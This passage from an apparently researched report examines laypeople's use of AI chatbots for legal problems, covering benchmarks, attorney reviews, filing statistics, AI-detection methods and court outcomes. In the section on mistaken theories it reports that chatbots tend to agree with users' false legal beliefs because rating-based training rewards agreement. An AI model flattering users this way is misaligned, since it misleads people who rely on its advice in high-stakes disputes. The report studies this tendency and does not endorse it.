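These numbers allow a rough check of Lou and Shin's prediction. Claude Opus 5, the stronger model here, leads Qwen3.8-Max by 0.18 when the user has supplied every fact but by only 0.08 when the user has left some out. Someone who leaves out key facts therefore gets about half the benefit of the better model, which fits Lou and Shin's worry. When the models could ask up to three rounds of questions, the lead was 0.13, about three-quarters of the full benefit. A chatbot that asks questions before answering could pass on much of the progress in legal reasoning to laypeople.

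The questions have to bring out the missing facts, though. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.56 after questions that did so and 0.39 after questions that did not, which is worse than asking nothing. The users in these conversations were simulated and answered cooperatively, whereas a real tenant may not know what kind of account the landlord used. The conversations were also limited to Chinese law.

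### Mistaken theories

Some people give a chatbot all the facts and still mislead it, because they start from a mistaken legal theory. The tenant believes that an unsworn list entitles her to triple damages, and a chatbot that agrees with her will write a confident letter saying so. Chatbots are prone to agree because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement.

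*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models handle clients who sincerely believe their own version of events. It simulates these clients from 461 Chinese and American court cases, with about two-thirds of the facts in dispute on average. The model plays the lawyer, interviews the client for up to ten turns and writes a memo, which other AI models grade against the court's findings.

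GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, picked up 84% of the facts. It covered only 58% of the follow-up questions that legal experts considered necessary and 54% of the legal points the memo should have addressed. Models often turned a client's unverified beliefs into legal arguments in the client's favour. They also did worse with clients who were deferential or said little than with cooperative and forthcoming ones. Deferential and reticent clients are probably common among people who have never dealt with a court.

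Escher and colleagues wrote 65 scenarios based on court decisions about non-lawyers who had given legal advice illegally, and put them to 23 chatbots. Four attorneys, with expertise in immigration, foreclosure or personal injury, each reviewed ten of the conversations and complained that chatbots failed to ask about important facts. The chatbots did not ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, which clients often overlook because, as one attorney put it, they "just focus on broken bones". When a homeowner asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots suggested options such as filing for bankruptcy but did not ask about the homeowner's finances or whether selling the house privately would bring in more money. One chatbot also suggested threatening an insurer with a complaint to the state regulator, which an attorney thought might count as extortion.

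Some of the models the attorneys reviewed were years old, but the foreclosure criticism also applied to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A fairer objection is that the attorneys compared the chatbots with good legal practice, while many people in these situations have no lawyer. The attorneys liked some things, including the lists of resources and the encouragement to seek help.

Chatbots once avoided much of this by declining to give advice, but newer ones are more willing to. Claude Fable 5 gave what courts would count as legal advice, rather than general information, 36 percentage points more often than Haiku 4.5 did. Across the 23 chatbots, the share of replies that suggested a lawyer or legal aid fell by a median of about 13 percentage points between the first and second reply. This change makes chatbots more useful to people who cannot get a lawyer, but it also makes the chatbots' mistakes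 more harmful.

### Trials with lawyers and with laypeople

Most trials of AI on legal work have involved people with legal training. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes several. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students drafting assignments. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measured drop in quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. In the 2026 paper's own trial, a custom tool for reviewing debt collectors' requests for default judgments made reviewers faster and more accurate.

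*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) compared a general model, OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal product called Vincent AI. Law students did six legal tasks with one of these tools or without AI. Both tools made them much faster on most tasks and improved their work. The general model also led to some invented material, while students with Vincent AI invented about as much as students without AI. Both tools date from 2024, before general chatbots routinely searched the web.

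It is unclear whether laypeople would gain as much from AI tools as law students, who can tell when a paragraph has drifted off the point. Experiments with laypeople have mostly measured other things, such as which facts they mention or whose advice they prefer. Schneiders and colleagues (2025) found that laypeople could tell a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's and still favoured the model's.

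The closest thing to a direct test comes from medicine. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 people in Britain short descriptions of symptoms and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Language models on their own named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using those models did so about a third of the time, no better than people who looked for answers in their usual way. Users often left out details, and they did not always pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting details from users, but the trial shows that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it.

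A legal version would randomly assign tenants or debtors to use a chatbot and have judges grade their filings. In a paper described in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), Neel Guha, Daniel Ho and colleagues recommend that testers with small budgets focus on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask a general chatbot. Ho says "we know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems".

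### Who checks the answer

The landlord's lawyer checks *Phillips* by reading it, but the tenant could read it and not recognise the sentence that defeats her claim. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 Reddit posts from 2023 to early 2026 in which people described using AI on their own legal problems. Only 17% reported checking the answer independently, for example against an official source, with a professional or with another model. Separately, in 20% of the threads the poster asked other Reddit users about the AI's advice while there was still time to change course. Some people probably checked without saying so, and Reddit users are not typical litigants, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

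About 10% of the posters asked several models and compared the answers. Comparing answers should catch many fabricated citations, since two models rarely invent the same case. It is less likely to catch a common misreading of the deposit law, because each model may have learned it from the same websites. It is also less likely to catch a missing fact, because the user leaves it out every time.

In the posts, people reported good results most often when the other side had no lawyer either, and least often when it had one. This is consistent with opposing lawyers finding mistakes that AI users missed, but cases against represented opponents may also be harder, and nobody verified the results.

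### The two-tier argument

Drew Simshaw, an American law professor, warned in 2022 that AI could produce a two-tiered system of legal services, in which people with money would have lawyers who use AI and everyone else would have only AI. Rachel Paterson, a student researcher at Canada's National Self-Represented Litigants Project, argued in a 2024 article that companies build legal AI for the firms that can pay for it, so self-represented litigants face lawyers whose tools are far more sophisticated than any available to the public. Park (2026) writes in *From Self-Representation to Smart Representation* that US law firms' AI programs are also generally unavailable to people without lawyers.

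Paterson's claim about quality was reasonable when she made it but is now outdated. ChatGPT tied with three legal products on accuracy in 2025, and general models with a free case-law database have improved since. A self-represented litigant with a good chatbot today probably has a better research tool than most law firms had in 2024. Simshaw's worry still applies because it concerns the lawyer as much as the software. Even if both sides have the same tool, only the side with a lawyer has someone who knows which facts to give it and can tell when the answer is wrong.

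People who can pay for a lawyer also get confidentiality, which accuracy tests do not measure. An opponent usually cannot obtain what a client tells her lawyer, but what people type into a consumer chatbot generally lacks that protection. An attorney in Escher and colleagues' study was alarmed to see a chatbot ask an immigrant about overstayed visas and past arrests.

Having a lawyer does not guarantee access to the upper tier of AI tools, however. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people who work in US public defence, representing criminal defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. Cost, confidentiality, restrictive office rules and disappointing tools limited their use of AI. Legal aid lawyers who defend tenants may well face similar limits.

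Park wants courts to let self-represented litigants use AI and to put attorneys in court self-help centres. If laypeople's and lawyers' tools are now roughly equal, those attorneys would need to do less research and could spend the time on what the chatbot tends to skip, such as asking where the landlord kept the deposit.

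## How many people now file without a lawyer, and how many use AI

More people now sue in US federal courts without a lawyer than at any time in the past two decades, and a growing share of complaints show signs of AI drafting. Two 2026 studies, one by Shah and Levy and one by Cohen-Sasson, counted federal cases and tested samples of complaints for AI-written text. A third 2026 study, by Daniel Ho and colleagues at Stanford, tested complaints from four state courts. Because the tests examined complaints, they provide better coverage of workers and consumers who sue than of tenants and debtors, who are mostly the ones being sued.

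### Federal cases without a lawyer

Shah and Levy used two sets of official records that cover more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since October 2004. They left out prisoners' suits, which follow their own rules, and mass litigation, in which thousands of people may sue over one recalled product. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2023 began two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

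| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The number of self-represented cases in 2025 was 79% above the earlier average. Represented cases grew by only about 7%, so self-represented cases account for 59% of the growth in civil filings. The self-represented share of filings stayed flat until fiscal 2024, which began ten months after ChatGPT's release.

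eDiscovery Today's *A Spike in Pro Se Filings Is Not Leading to Success* (2026) gives a 2026 count of 29,323 cases as of May, taken from another website's summary. If the count runs from October 2025 to the end of May, the pace is about 44,000 cases a year, which would be a much smaller rise than in 2025. If it starts in January, the pace is about 70,000 a year. The summary doesn't make the start date clear, so the count shows at most that filings have not fallen.

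Plaintiffs account for nearly all of the rise. They brought an average of 19,705 cases a year without a lawyer in fiscal 2015 to 2022, and 39,167 in 2025. Over the same period, cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. That number would probably have risen if chatbots were leading many more defendants to answer federal suits. Most eviction and debt suits go to state courts, however, so federal cases are a poor place to look for this effect.

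The rise is also concentrated in the kinds of case that people often handled without a lawyer before AI, as Shah and Levy's model predicts. They call this half of the cases simple, including foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the other half complex, including insurance and product liability. Dividing the cases at other points gave similar results. The federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for the kinds of dispute that make up 63% of the simple cases, which suggests that a layperson with some help could draft the complaint in most of them.

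Cohen-Sasson studied about 2.8 million filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025 and counted only cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. Their share rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. The second figure is an average over almost three years, so it doesn't measure the same thing as Shah and Levy's 16.8%. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, Cohen-Sasson's share had reached 22.3%. Shah and Levy's second set of records, which excludes mass litigation more thoroughly, gives 19.9% for fiscal 2025. About one federal civil case in five is therefore a better estimate of the recent level than one in six.

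Cohen-Sasson found no clear jump in the share of people filing without a lawyer when ChatGPT came out, but the share began growing faster, by 3.0 percentage points a year instead of less than 0.1. The change remained after controlling for the district, the kind of case and the pandemic. By the end of the period, the share was about eight points above where the old trend would have put it. The gradual rise could reflect the time people take to hear about a new tool and learn to use it, but it could also reflect gradually worsening household finances.

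In civil rights cases, the self-represented share rose from 28% to 36%. In "other statutory" cases, a broad category that includes consumer credit suits, it rose from 11% to 20%. It stayed flat in intellectual property and fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and 3.7 points in immigration cases. These declines seem to conflict with Shah and Levy's worry about federal agencies, since they name immigration and benefits appeals among the categories with the largest increases. Both findings may be correct, because the share can fall while the number of self-represented cases rises, if represented cases rise faster. But Cohen-Sasson's figures don't show that people suing over Social Security are replacing lawyers with chatbots.

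### New litigants or former clients

Some of the new self-represented plaintiffs may have dropped a lawyer, like the worker in the example based on Shah and Levy's model. Only newcomers, like her colleague, narrow the entry gap.

Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, while represented plaintiffs filed 1,017 fewer. If every missing represented case had become a self-represented one, plaintiffs switching from lawyers to self-representation would explain a little under half of the rise. The true share is probably smaller, because both kinds of filing rose in civil rights, and represented filings in "other statutory" cases were already falling before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy's records show no fall in represented cases, although new clients could have offset the loss of old ones.

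Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes one likely newcomer to filing without a lawyer. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities that had rejected his son, alleging discrimination against Asian American applicants. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none took the cases. In early 2025, he and his son used AI to draft the complaints and filed them themselves.

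Cohen-Sasson's data suggest that newcomers like Zhong are common among people whose complaints look AI-written. Among plaintiffs who wrote their complaints freely after ChatGPT's release, 79% of those with AI-flagged complaints were filing for the first time, against 70% of the others. "First time" means the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, so it includes people who had sued in other courts or over other matters. The gap makes it unlikely that a few habitual litigants are producing most of the AI-flagged complaints. Shah and Levy's early results, which identify repeat filers only by last name, suggest that existing filers are suing more often but that new filers matter more.

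Plaintiffs with AI-flagged complaints were not clearly poorer or richer than the others. A plaintiff who declares under penalty of perjury that she cannot pay the $405 federal filing fee can ask to file without paying it up front. The records showed such a waiver for 27% of AI-flagged complaints and 24% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among all self-represented plaintiffs, the share with waivers fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release, so the growth in self-represented filings has come disproportionately from people who can pay $405 but perhaps not a lawyer's fee.

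AI-flagged complaints also came from women slightly more often (20% against 15%), but this result is borderline and relies on software that guesses gender from first names.

### Signs of AI in federal complaints

To check for AI directly, Shah and Levy ran 200 randomly chosen federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%.

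The sample of 1,600 complaints includes some filed by lawyers, so that 18% is not the share of self-represented people who use AI, but Georgetown Law's response to the study treats all 1,600 as filed by self-represented people. The sample probably contains too many lawyers' complaints because it comes from CourtListener's archive, which relies on uploads from users, who are mostly attorneys, journalists and researchers.

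Cohen-Sasson looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints from civil rights and "other statutory" cases filed in fiscal 2018 to 2025. Instead of a commercial detector, the study relies on three features of the text:

- how much sentence length varies, because people tend to mix long and short sentences more than AI does
- how often the text uses words that AI models overuse ("delve" is a well-known example)
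- how varied the vocabulary is within each short stretch of text, since AI tends to repeat itself less

Cohen-Sasson ranked the complaints on each of the three features and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so the important number is the increase in the share of complaints flagged. After ChatGPT's release, that share rose by 13.9 percentage points for complaints that people wrote freely and by 4.3 points for complaints on court forms, which makes sense because a form leaves less room for AI prose.

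Moving the cutoff up or down changed the 13.9% to between 10.3% and 15.4%. The features also appear together more often now, which is more persuasive. Before ChatGPT, 2.1% of freely written complaints ranked high on all three, and afterwards 8.3% did. The later share is 2.6 times what we would expect if the features were unrelated, up from 1.3 times. Cohen-Sasson also found that the flagged share closely tracks ChatGPT's user numbers, but almost anything that rose steadily for three years would do so.

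The changes in the individual features are small, and a change in who sues could cause some of them. For instance, vocabulary became only 1% more varied. The fall in fee waivers suggests that filers are now somewhat better off, so they may also be better educated and use more varied words. That would not easily explain why the words AI overuses also became more common.

### Signs of AI in state courts

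State courts handle most American civil cases, and AI detectors do badly on the documents people file there. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that legal writing's narrow vocabulary and repeated boilerplate make AI text hard to distinguish from human text, and that the companies that train detectors may not have used legal documents. Ho and colleagues ran one detector on a set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, and it flagged between 10% and 98% of them, depending on the settings.

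The researchers needed legal documents that they knew contained AI text. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of cases in which judges have accused parties of citing nonexistent decisions or admonished them for it. People rarely invent case law themselves, so a filing with a fabricated citation almost certainly involved AI. The researchers calibrated the detectors on nearly 1,000 such filings and a set of comparison documents. Their method, ScoreMix, estimates how many new complaints resemble the filings with fabricated citations more than filings from before ChatGPT.

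In Santa Clara County, the share of complaints filed by people without lawyers that had signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints in the county also had such signs. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the overall share of complaints with signs of AI was more than a third in both Santa Clara and San Francisco counties.

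If the share of AI-assisted complaints is only a little higher overall than among lawyers, self-represented plaintiffs must have filed a fairly small minority of the Santa Clara complaints. Lawyers therefore probably filed most of the AI-assisted ones, even though people without lawyers were about twice as likely to use AI.

These figures exclude debt collection suits. Companies file those in bulk through lawyers, using templates that change little except for the name and the amount. Such complaints contain almost no original text for a detector to analyze, and there are so many that they would dominate the results. Excluding them is sensible, but it removes the type of case in which a person without a lawyer most often faces a company that has one. It also means the figures can't be used to estimate how many debtors use a chatbot to write an answer.

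The calibration relies on filings with fabricated citations, which reflect careless AI use. Someone who rewrote the chatbot's draft in her own words would look more like a writer from before ChatGPT, so the method probably undercounts careful users. It could also mistake some lay writing for AI, but a constant error rate would have affected 2024 as much as 2026 and could not explain the rise from 19% to 72%.

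The three studies give very different answers to the question of how many people use AI:

| Complaints | Period | Signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, with and without lawyers (Shah and Levy) | early 2026 | 18% |
| Federal, self-represented, freely written (Cohen-Sasson) | December 2022 to September 2025 | 13.9% above the old baseline |
| Santa Clara County, self-represented, no debt suits (Stanford) | 2026 | 72% |
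| Santa Clara County, lawyers, no debt suits (Stanford) | 2026 | about a third |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different dates. Cohen-Sasson's figure is an average that includes 2023, when few people drafted complaints with AI, and stops before 2026. Santa Clara County is also in Silicon Valley, where people may have taken up AI sooner. But location can't fully explain the difference, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal region that includes California, has the lowest flagged share in Cohen-Sasson's data (15%, against 33% in the Tenth Circuit). Cohen-Sasson's measure probably also misses a lot of AI text that the Stanford method would catch.

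None of the studies can detect someone who asks a chatbot about the filing deadline and then writes the complaint herself. Ho says that many self-represented litigants now use AI in place of an internet search or a trip to the library. The share of these litigants who get some help from AI is therefore probably higher than the share whose complaints show it.

### How far to trust the detectors

Shah and Levy chose the AI detector Pangram because Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found it was the only one of four detectors to keep false alarms below 0.5% without losing accuracy. In its response, Georgetown Law calls AI detection "a suspect research method". It objects that this comparison did not include legal text, and that detectors tend to do worse on kinds of writing that their makers did not test.

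Pangram wrongly flagged only one of Shah and Levy's 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms cannot explain an 18% rate in 2026. Missed AI text is a bigger problem. Ho and colleagues found that Pangram and another detector, EditLens, either failed to spot AI in the filings with fabricated citations or needed a lot of tuning first. Georgetown Law also cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. Both findings suggest that 18% is too low.

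Georgetown Law's other objection is that detectors wrongly flag people who write English as a second language, many of whom have no lawyer. Shah and Levy's check is weaker here because their sample leans toward documents that lawyers wrote. Cohen-Sasson's baseline is better suited because it covers self-represented plaintiffs from before ChatGPT. If the measure wrongly flags second-language writers, it did so in the baseline too, so subtracting the baseline removes most of the error unless such writers have become much more common since. One of the measure's three features, a varied vocabulary, probably also makes it less likely to flag them.

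Deciding what counts as AI use is also difficult. Above the Law's *Dear Law Review editors* quotes research in which Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of texts that people had written and then edited lightly with AI. A complaint that Zhong wrote and asked a chatbot to polish might count the same as one that a chatbot wrote from a two-line request. The distinction matters when estimating whether AI led more people to sue, because someone who only wanted her grammar fixed would probably have sued anyway.

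### Did AI cause the rise?

ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone at once, so researchers have no group without it for comparison. Shah and Levy argue that the pattern is hard to explain if AI played no role, but they do not claim to have identified a causal effect. Jason Tashea, of the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that the important question is whether AI leads to cases that would otherwise not have come to court, and that nobody has been able to answer it.

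Like Georgetown Law, Tashea points to economic hardship. Consumer debt and defaults have risen, and self-represented federal filings also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. Georgetown Law, using Shah and Levy's data, puts the increase at 42% between 2008 and 2012, with the self-represented share rising from 10% to 14%. If that is right, the two decades before ChatGPT were less stable than Shah and Levy suggest. But the recent rise was still faster, at 52% in two years, even though unemployment stayed near 4% for most of that period, compared with a peak of 10% after the 2008 crash.

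The mix of litigants also counts against hardship as the main cause. If debt were driving the rise, federal courts should have seen more self-represented defendants, but their number has fallen. If plaintiffs were poorer, a larger share should have fee waivers, but that share has dropped. Neither point is decisive, because debt suits mostly go to state courts and a family can be unable to afford a lawyer without being poor enough for a waiver. Shah and Levy's finding that 2025 filings beat the previous record in all but six states rules out local causes but not hardship, which is also national.

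Georgetown Law raises a political explanation for the rise that neither study's checks address well. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that polices lenders, had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost 70% of its attorneys. People who once relied on the government to sue might now sue for themselves in civil rights and consumer cases, where the rise is steepest. This could account for some of the jump of about 10,000 cases in fiscal 2025, but not for the increase from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration.

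Self-represented filings in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide their delayed applications. Online communities had spread instructions for suing in Vermont, a small court with a fast docket. Shah and Levy found that removing Vermont lowers the national self-represented share for fiscal 2024 only from 17.1% to 16.6%. Vermont also can't explain the rise in simple cases, because these immigration suits belong to the complex half.

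AI's role is unusually easy to see in Vermont. One widely shared guide told applicants to have Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot draft the petition, then pay a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. Long delays gave people a reason to sue, and the guides told them where to file. A chatbot made drafting nearly free, but it is unclear how many people would have filed with only a good template.

Cohen-Sasson's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the national rise AI drafting could explain. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 6,420 cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, of which 2,271, or 35%, were extra. Signs of AI increased by 13.9 points in freely written complaints and by 4.3 points in those on forms. If the measure caught all AI drafting, AI-written complaints could account for less than half of the extra cases, even if none of those plaintiffs would have filed without AI.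 If it misses most AI drafting, as the Santa Clara results suggest, AI could account for all of them. The dispute over detectors therefore affects how much of the rise can be attributed to AI. A survey asking new filers what they would have done without a chatbot would help to settle how much AI contributed.

AI could add the most cases in state courts, because filing there is usually cheaper and simpler. Civil filings in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, driven by contract disputes, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, said that court administrators do not know for certain whether AI is the reason. Contract disputes include debt collection suits, so much of the growth may have come from companies with lawyers suing people who have none.

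## Whether people who file with AI do better in court

More people now sue without a lawyer, but there is little sign that each person's chance of winning has improved. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismiss complaints that look AI-written more often than other complaints, and Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases end in much the same way as they did before ChatGPT. AI probably changed who files as well as how well they file, so neither result proves that it made anyone's case worse.

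### Complaints that look AI-written

Cohen-Sasson compared the results of 406 AI-flagged complaints with those of 1,911 others. All came from closed cases, and people without lawyers had written them after ChatGPT's release without using court forms. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4, but the people who filed them did no better.

| | AI-flagged | Others |
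|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% (3 of 47) | 8.4% (28 of 333) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in dismissals (p = 0.006) and early endings (p = 0.002), but it could easily explain the gap in win rates (p = 0.64). Only three plaintiffs with flagged complaints won, so their true win rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

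The complaints not flagged as AI-written probably include many that people drafted with a chatbot and then rewrote in their own words. The gap in dismissals may therefore reflect filing a chatbot's draft unedited more than using a chatbot.

### Why unfinished cases distort the results

Researchers can only see the outcomes of cases that have ended, and the recent cases that have already ended are not typical. Suppose judges dismiss half of all cases after six months and the other half settle after 18 months. At the end of 2025, all the cases filed in early 2023 have ended, half of them in dismissal. Of the cases filed in spring 2025, only the dismissed ones have ended, so the dismissal rate appears to be 100%.

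This affects Cohen-Sasson's comparison because AI-flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are newer on average. In the example, suppose 100 people filed in early 2023, 10 of them with flagged complaints, and another 100 filed in spring 2025, 30 of them with flagged complaints. Suppose also that judges treat both kinds alike. By the end of 2025, 25 of the flagged cases have ended, 20 of them in dismissal (80%), and 125 of the other cases have ended, 80 of them in dismissal (64%). Timing alone has produced a 16-point gap, about twice the one in the table. Real cases don't divide so neatly, so the distortion is probably smaller, but it could account for much of the 7.5 points. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the problem and expects better estimates once more cases have ended.

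Shah and Levy deal with this by giving every case the same amount of time. They include only cases filed at least 180 days before their data end on 31 December 2025, and count only endings within 180 days of filing. In the example, this leaves only the dismissals from both years, so the false rise disappears. But it also leaves out the outcomes of slower cases. Judging by Shah and Levy's quarterly counts, only about a third of self-represented cases end within 180 days. A longer window would include more outcomes but leave out the newest cases, in which AI use is most common.

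| How self-represented cases ended within 180 days | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented litigant lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented litigant won | under 1% | under 1% |

The win rate here is lower than Cohen-Sasson's mainly because it is a share of all the cases, including dismissals and settlements.

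The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Flagged complaints were about a sixth of those Cohen-Sasson compared, so even if the whole 7.5-point gap is real, it would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about 1.3 points, well within the rise in Shah and Levy's table.

Shah and Levy expected cheaper filing to draw in weaker cases, but they conclude that case quality has not detectably changed. The share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days hasn't changed either, and it should have risen if judges were dismissing many hopeless claims. Georgetown Law sees a possible improvement in the same figures, since people without lawyers lose less often and settle more often.

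The fall in losses is probably less encouraging than it looks. Shah and Levy's self-represented cases include those in which only the defendant lacks a lawyer, and these defendants lose far more often than they win. Such cases made up about 19% of the total in fiscal 2015 to 2022 but only 9% in fiscal 2025, because so many more plaintiffs were filing. If, for example, 60% of the defendants' cases and 10% of the plaintiffs' cases ended in a loss, this shift would cut the overall share of losses from about 19% to 14%, even if nobody's chances had improved.

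The growth in settlements is better news. Before ChatGPT, about 2,000 self-represented cases a quarter ended within 180 days, and roughly 390 of them settled. By the second quarter of 2025, more than 4,000 ended that quickly, and more than 900 of them settled. If the kinds of cases people filed before ChatGPT still settle at the same rate, about a quarter of the extra cases settled, compared with a fifth before. This is evidence against the idea that AI mostly brings in worthless claims.

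However, court records rarely show what a settlement paid, and some of these cases may not be settlements in the ordinary sense. For example, Vermont had about 1,000 suits over immigration delays in fiscal 2025, or 250 a quarter. Such suits often end without a judgment once the agency acts, and the statistics don't count them as wins even when the applicant gets the decision she sued for. If court clerks recorded those endings as settlements, they could make up a sizeable part of the increase, although Shah and Levy report that leaving out Vermont does not change their overall results.

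### How the win rate can fall while every filer gains

Suppose 100 people file without AI and 10 of them win. AI then raises their chance of winning to 12% and leads another 100 people to file, each with a 4% chance.

| | People who file | Chance of winning | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| With AI, people who would have filed anyway | 100 | 12% | 12 |
| With AI, newcomers | 100 | 4% | 4 |
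| With AI, everyone | 200 | 8% | 16 |

The win rate has fallen from 10% to 8%, but six more people win, and every filer has a better chance than before. If the newcomers rely on AI more than the others, their complaints are more likely to look AI-written, and a comparison like Cohen-Sasson's will make AI seem harmful. It is plausible that newcomers do rely on AI more, since AI-flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers.

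Making filing easier should bring in people with weaker claims. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, use a model much like Shah and Levy's, in which people file alone only if the expected award exceeds the effort of drafting. If a claim is worth $20,000 and a person values the effort of drafting at $1,000, filing is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 5%. If AI cuts that effort to $400, the threshold falls to 2%, so people with chances between 2% and 5% file too. In the paper's version, everyone has the same chance of winning and the new filers have smaller claims, but the reasoning is the same.

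The win rate among people without lawyers can also rise while fewer people win overall. Suppose that alongside the original 100 people, another 20 have lawyers and 10 of them win. AI persuades all 20 to drop their lawyers, and only 4 win alone. The win rate among people without lawyers rises from 10% to almost 12% because the 20 who joined the group have stronger cases, but the total number of winners falls from 20 to 14. The 20 save their lawyers' fees, so some of them may still be better off.

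Filing counts can't show how often this happens. In Zhang, Esposito and Yang's data, represented cases grew by 21% between fiscal 2022 and 2025 but were still 3% below their 2019 level.

### What would count as evidence of harm

The simplest improvement would be to count everyone who could have filed, including those who didn't. If 1,000 people had a claim in the first example, the share who win something rises from 1% to 1.6% with AI, regardless of how many others file and lose. For discrimination suits, a researcher could track everyone who receives the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's notice that they may sue. This is easier for evictions and debt claims, because the landlord or lender decides who gets sued. A fall in the share of all sued tenants who keep their homes would be a much worse sign than a fall in the success rate of tenants who file an answer.

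Another approach is to compare claims of equal strength. Lawyers could rate each claim from its underlying facts without knowing who had used AI, which is close to something Cohen-Sasson proposes. If judges dismissed AI-assisted complaints more often among equally strong claims, the drafting would be the likely cause. If the difference disappeared, it probably came from differences in who filed.

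James Tyminski, a lawyer for Ohio businesses, told Law360 about a case in which AI may have harmed a litigant. A woman suing one of his firm's clients filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks she drafted with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her whole case. Tyminski believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer. His opinion carries some weight because he represents the other side and has no reason to overstate her claim. But whether AI harmed her depends on what she would have done without it. If no lawyer would have taken her case, she might have recovered nothing either way.

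The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that randomly offers AI help to people who already have a case, then counts the results for everyone offered it, as the legal aid trials did. Nobody appears to have completed such a trial for litigants in court.

*Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants*, from the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, describes the nearest equivalent, a study of an Arizona website, apparently without AI, where tenants facing eviction could research defences, download arguments and automatically fill in answers and counterclaims. The website had no effect on whether tenants attended court or how their cases ended. Hispanic tenants who received the link became more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order that lets a landlord retake a home, and corporate landlords became less likely to drop their cases. Subgroup results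 like these can arise by chance, but the lack of an overall effect is discouraging because the website did much of the paperwork that a tenant might ask a chatbot to do.

Better evidence may come from Los Angeles. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered a randomised trial with tenants there that will count answers, default judgments, dismissals and eviction orders. Another team is piloting AI tools in the same court but has not yet announced any results (Stanford, *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*, 2026).

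### Evidence from complaints about banks and lenders

The best estimate of AI's effect on results comes from outside the courts. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied more than a million complaints Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2015 and March 2024. The bureau passes each complaint to the company, which has to respond and may offer a refund or another remedy, such as easier loan terms.

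After ChatGPT's release, companies offered some relief in 49.3% of the complaints that a detector marked as almost certainly AI-written, compared with 39.9% of those it marked as almost certainly human. Since the two groups may differ in other ways, Shin and colleagues used two facts about the consumer's zip code that predicted AI use but should not otherwise affect the company's decision. These were the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Using only the differences in AI use that these facts predict, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

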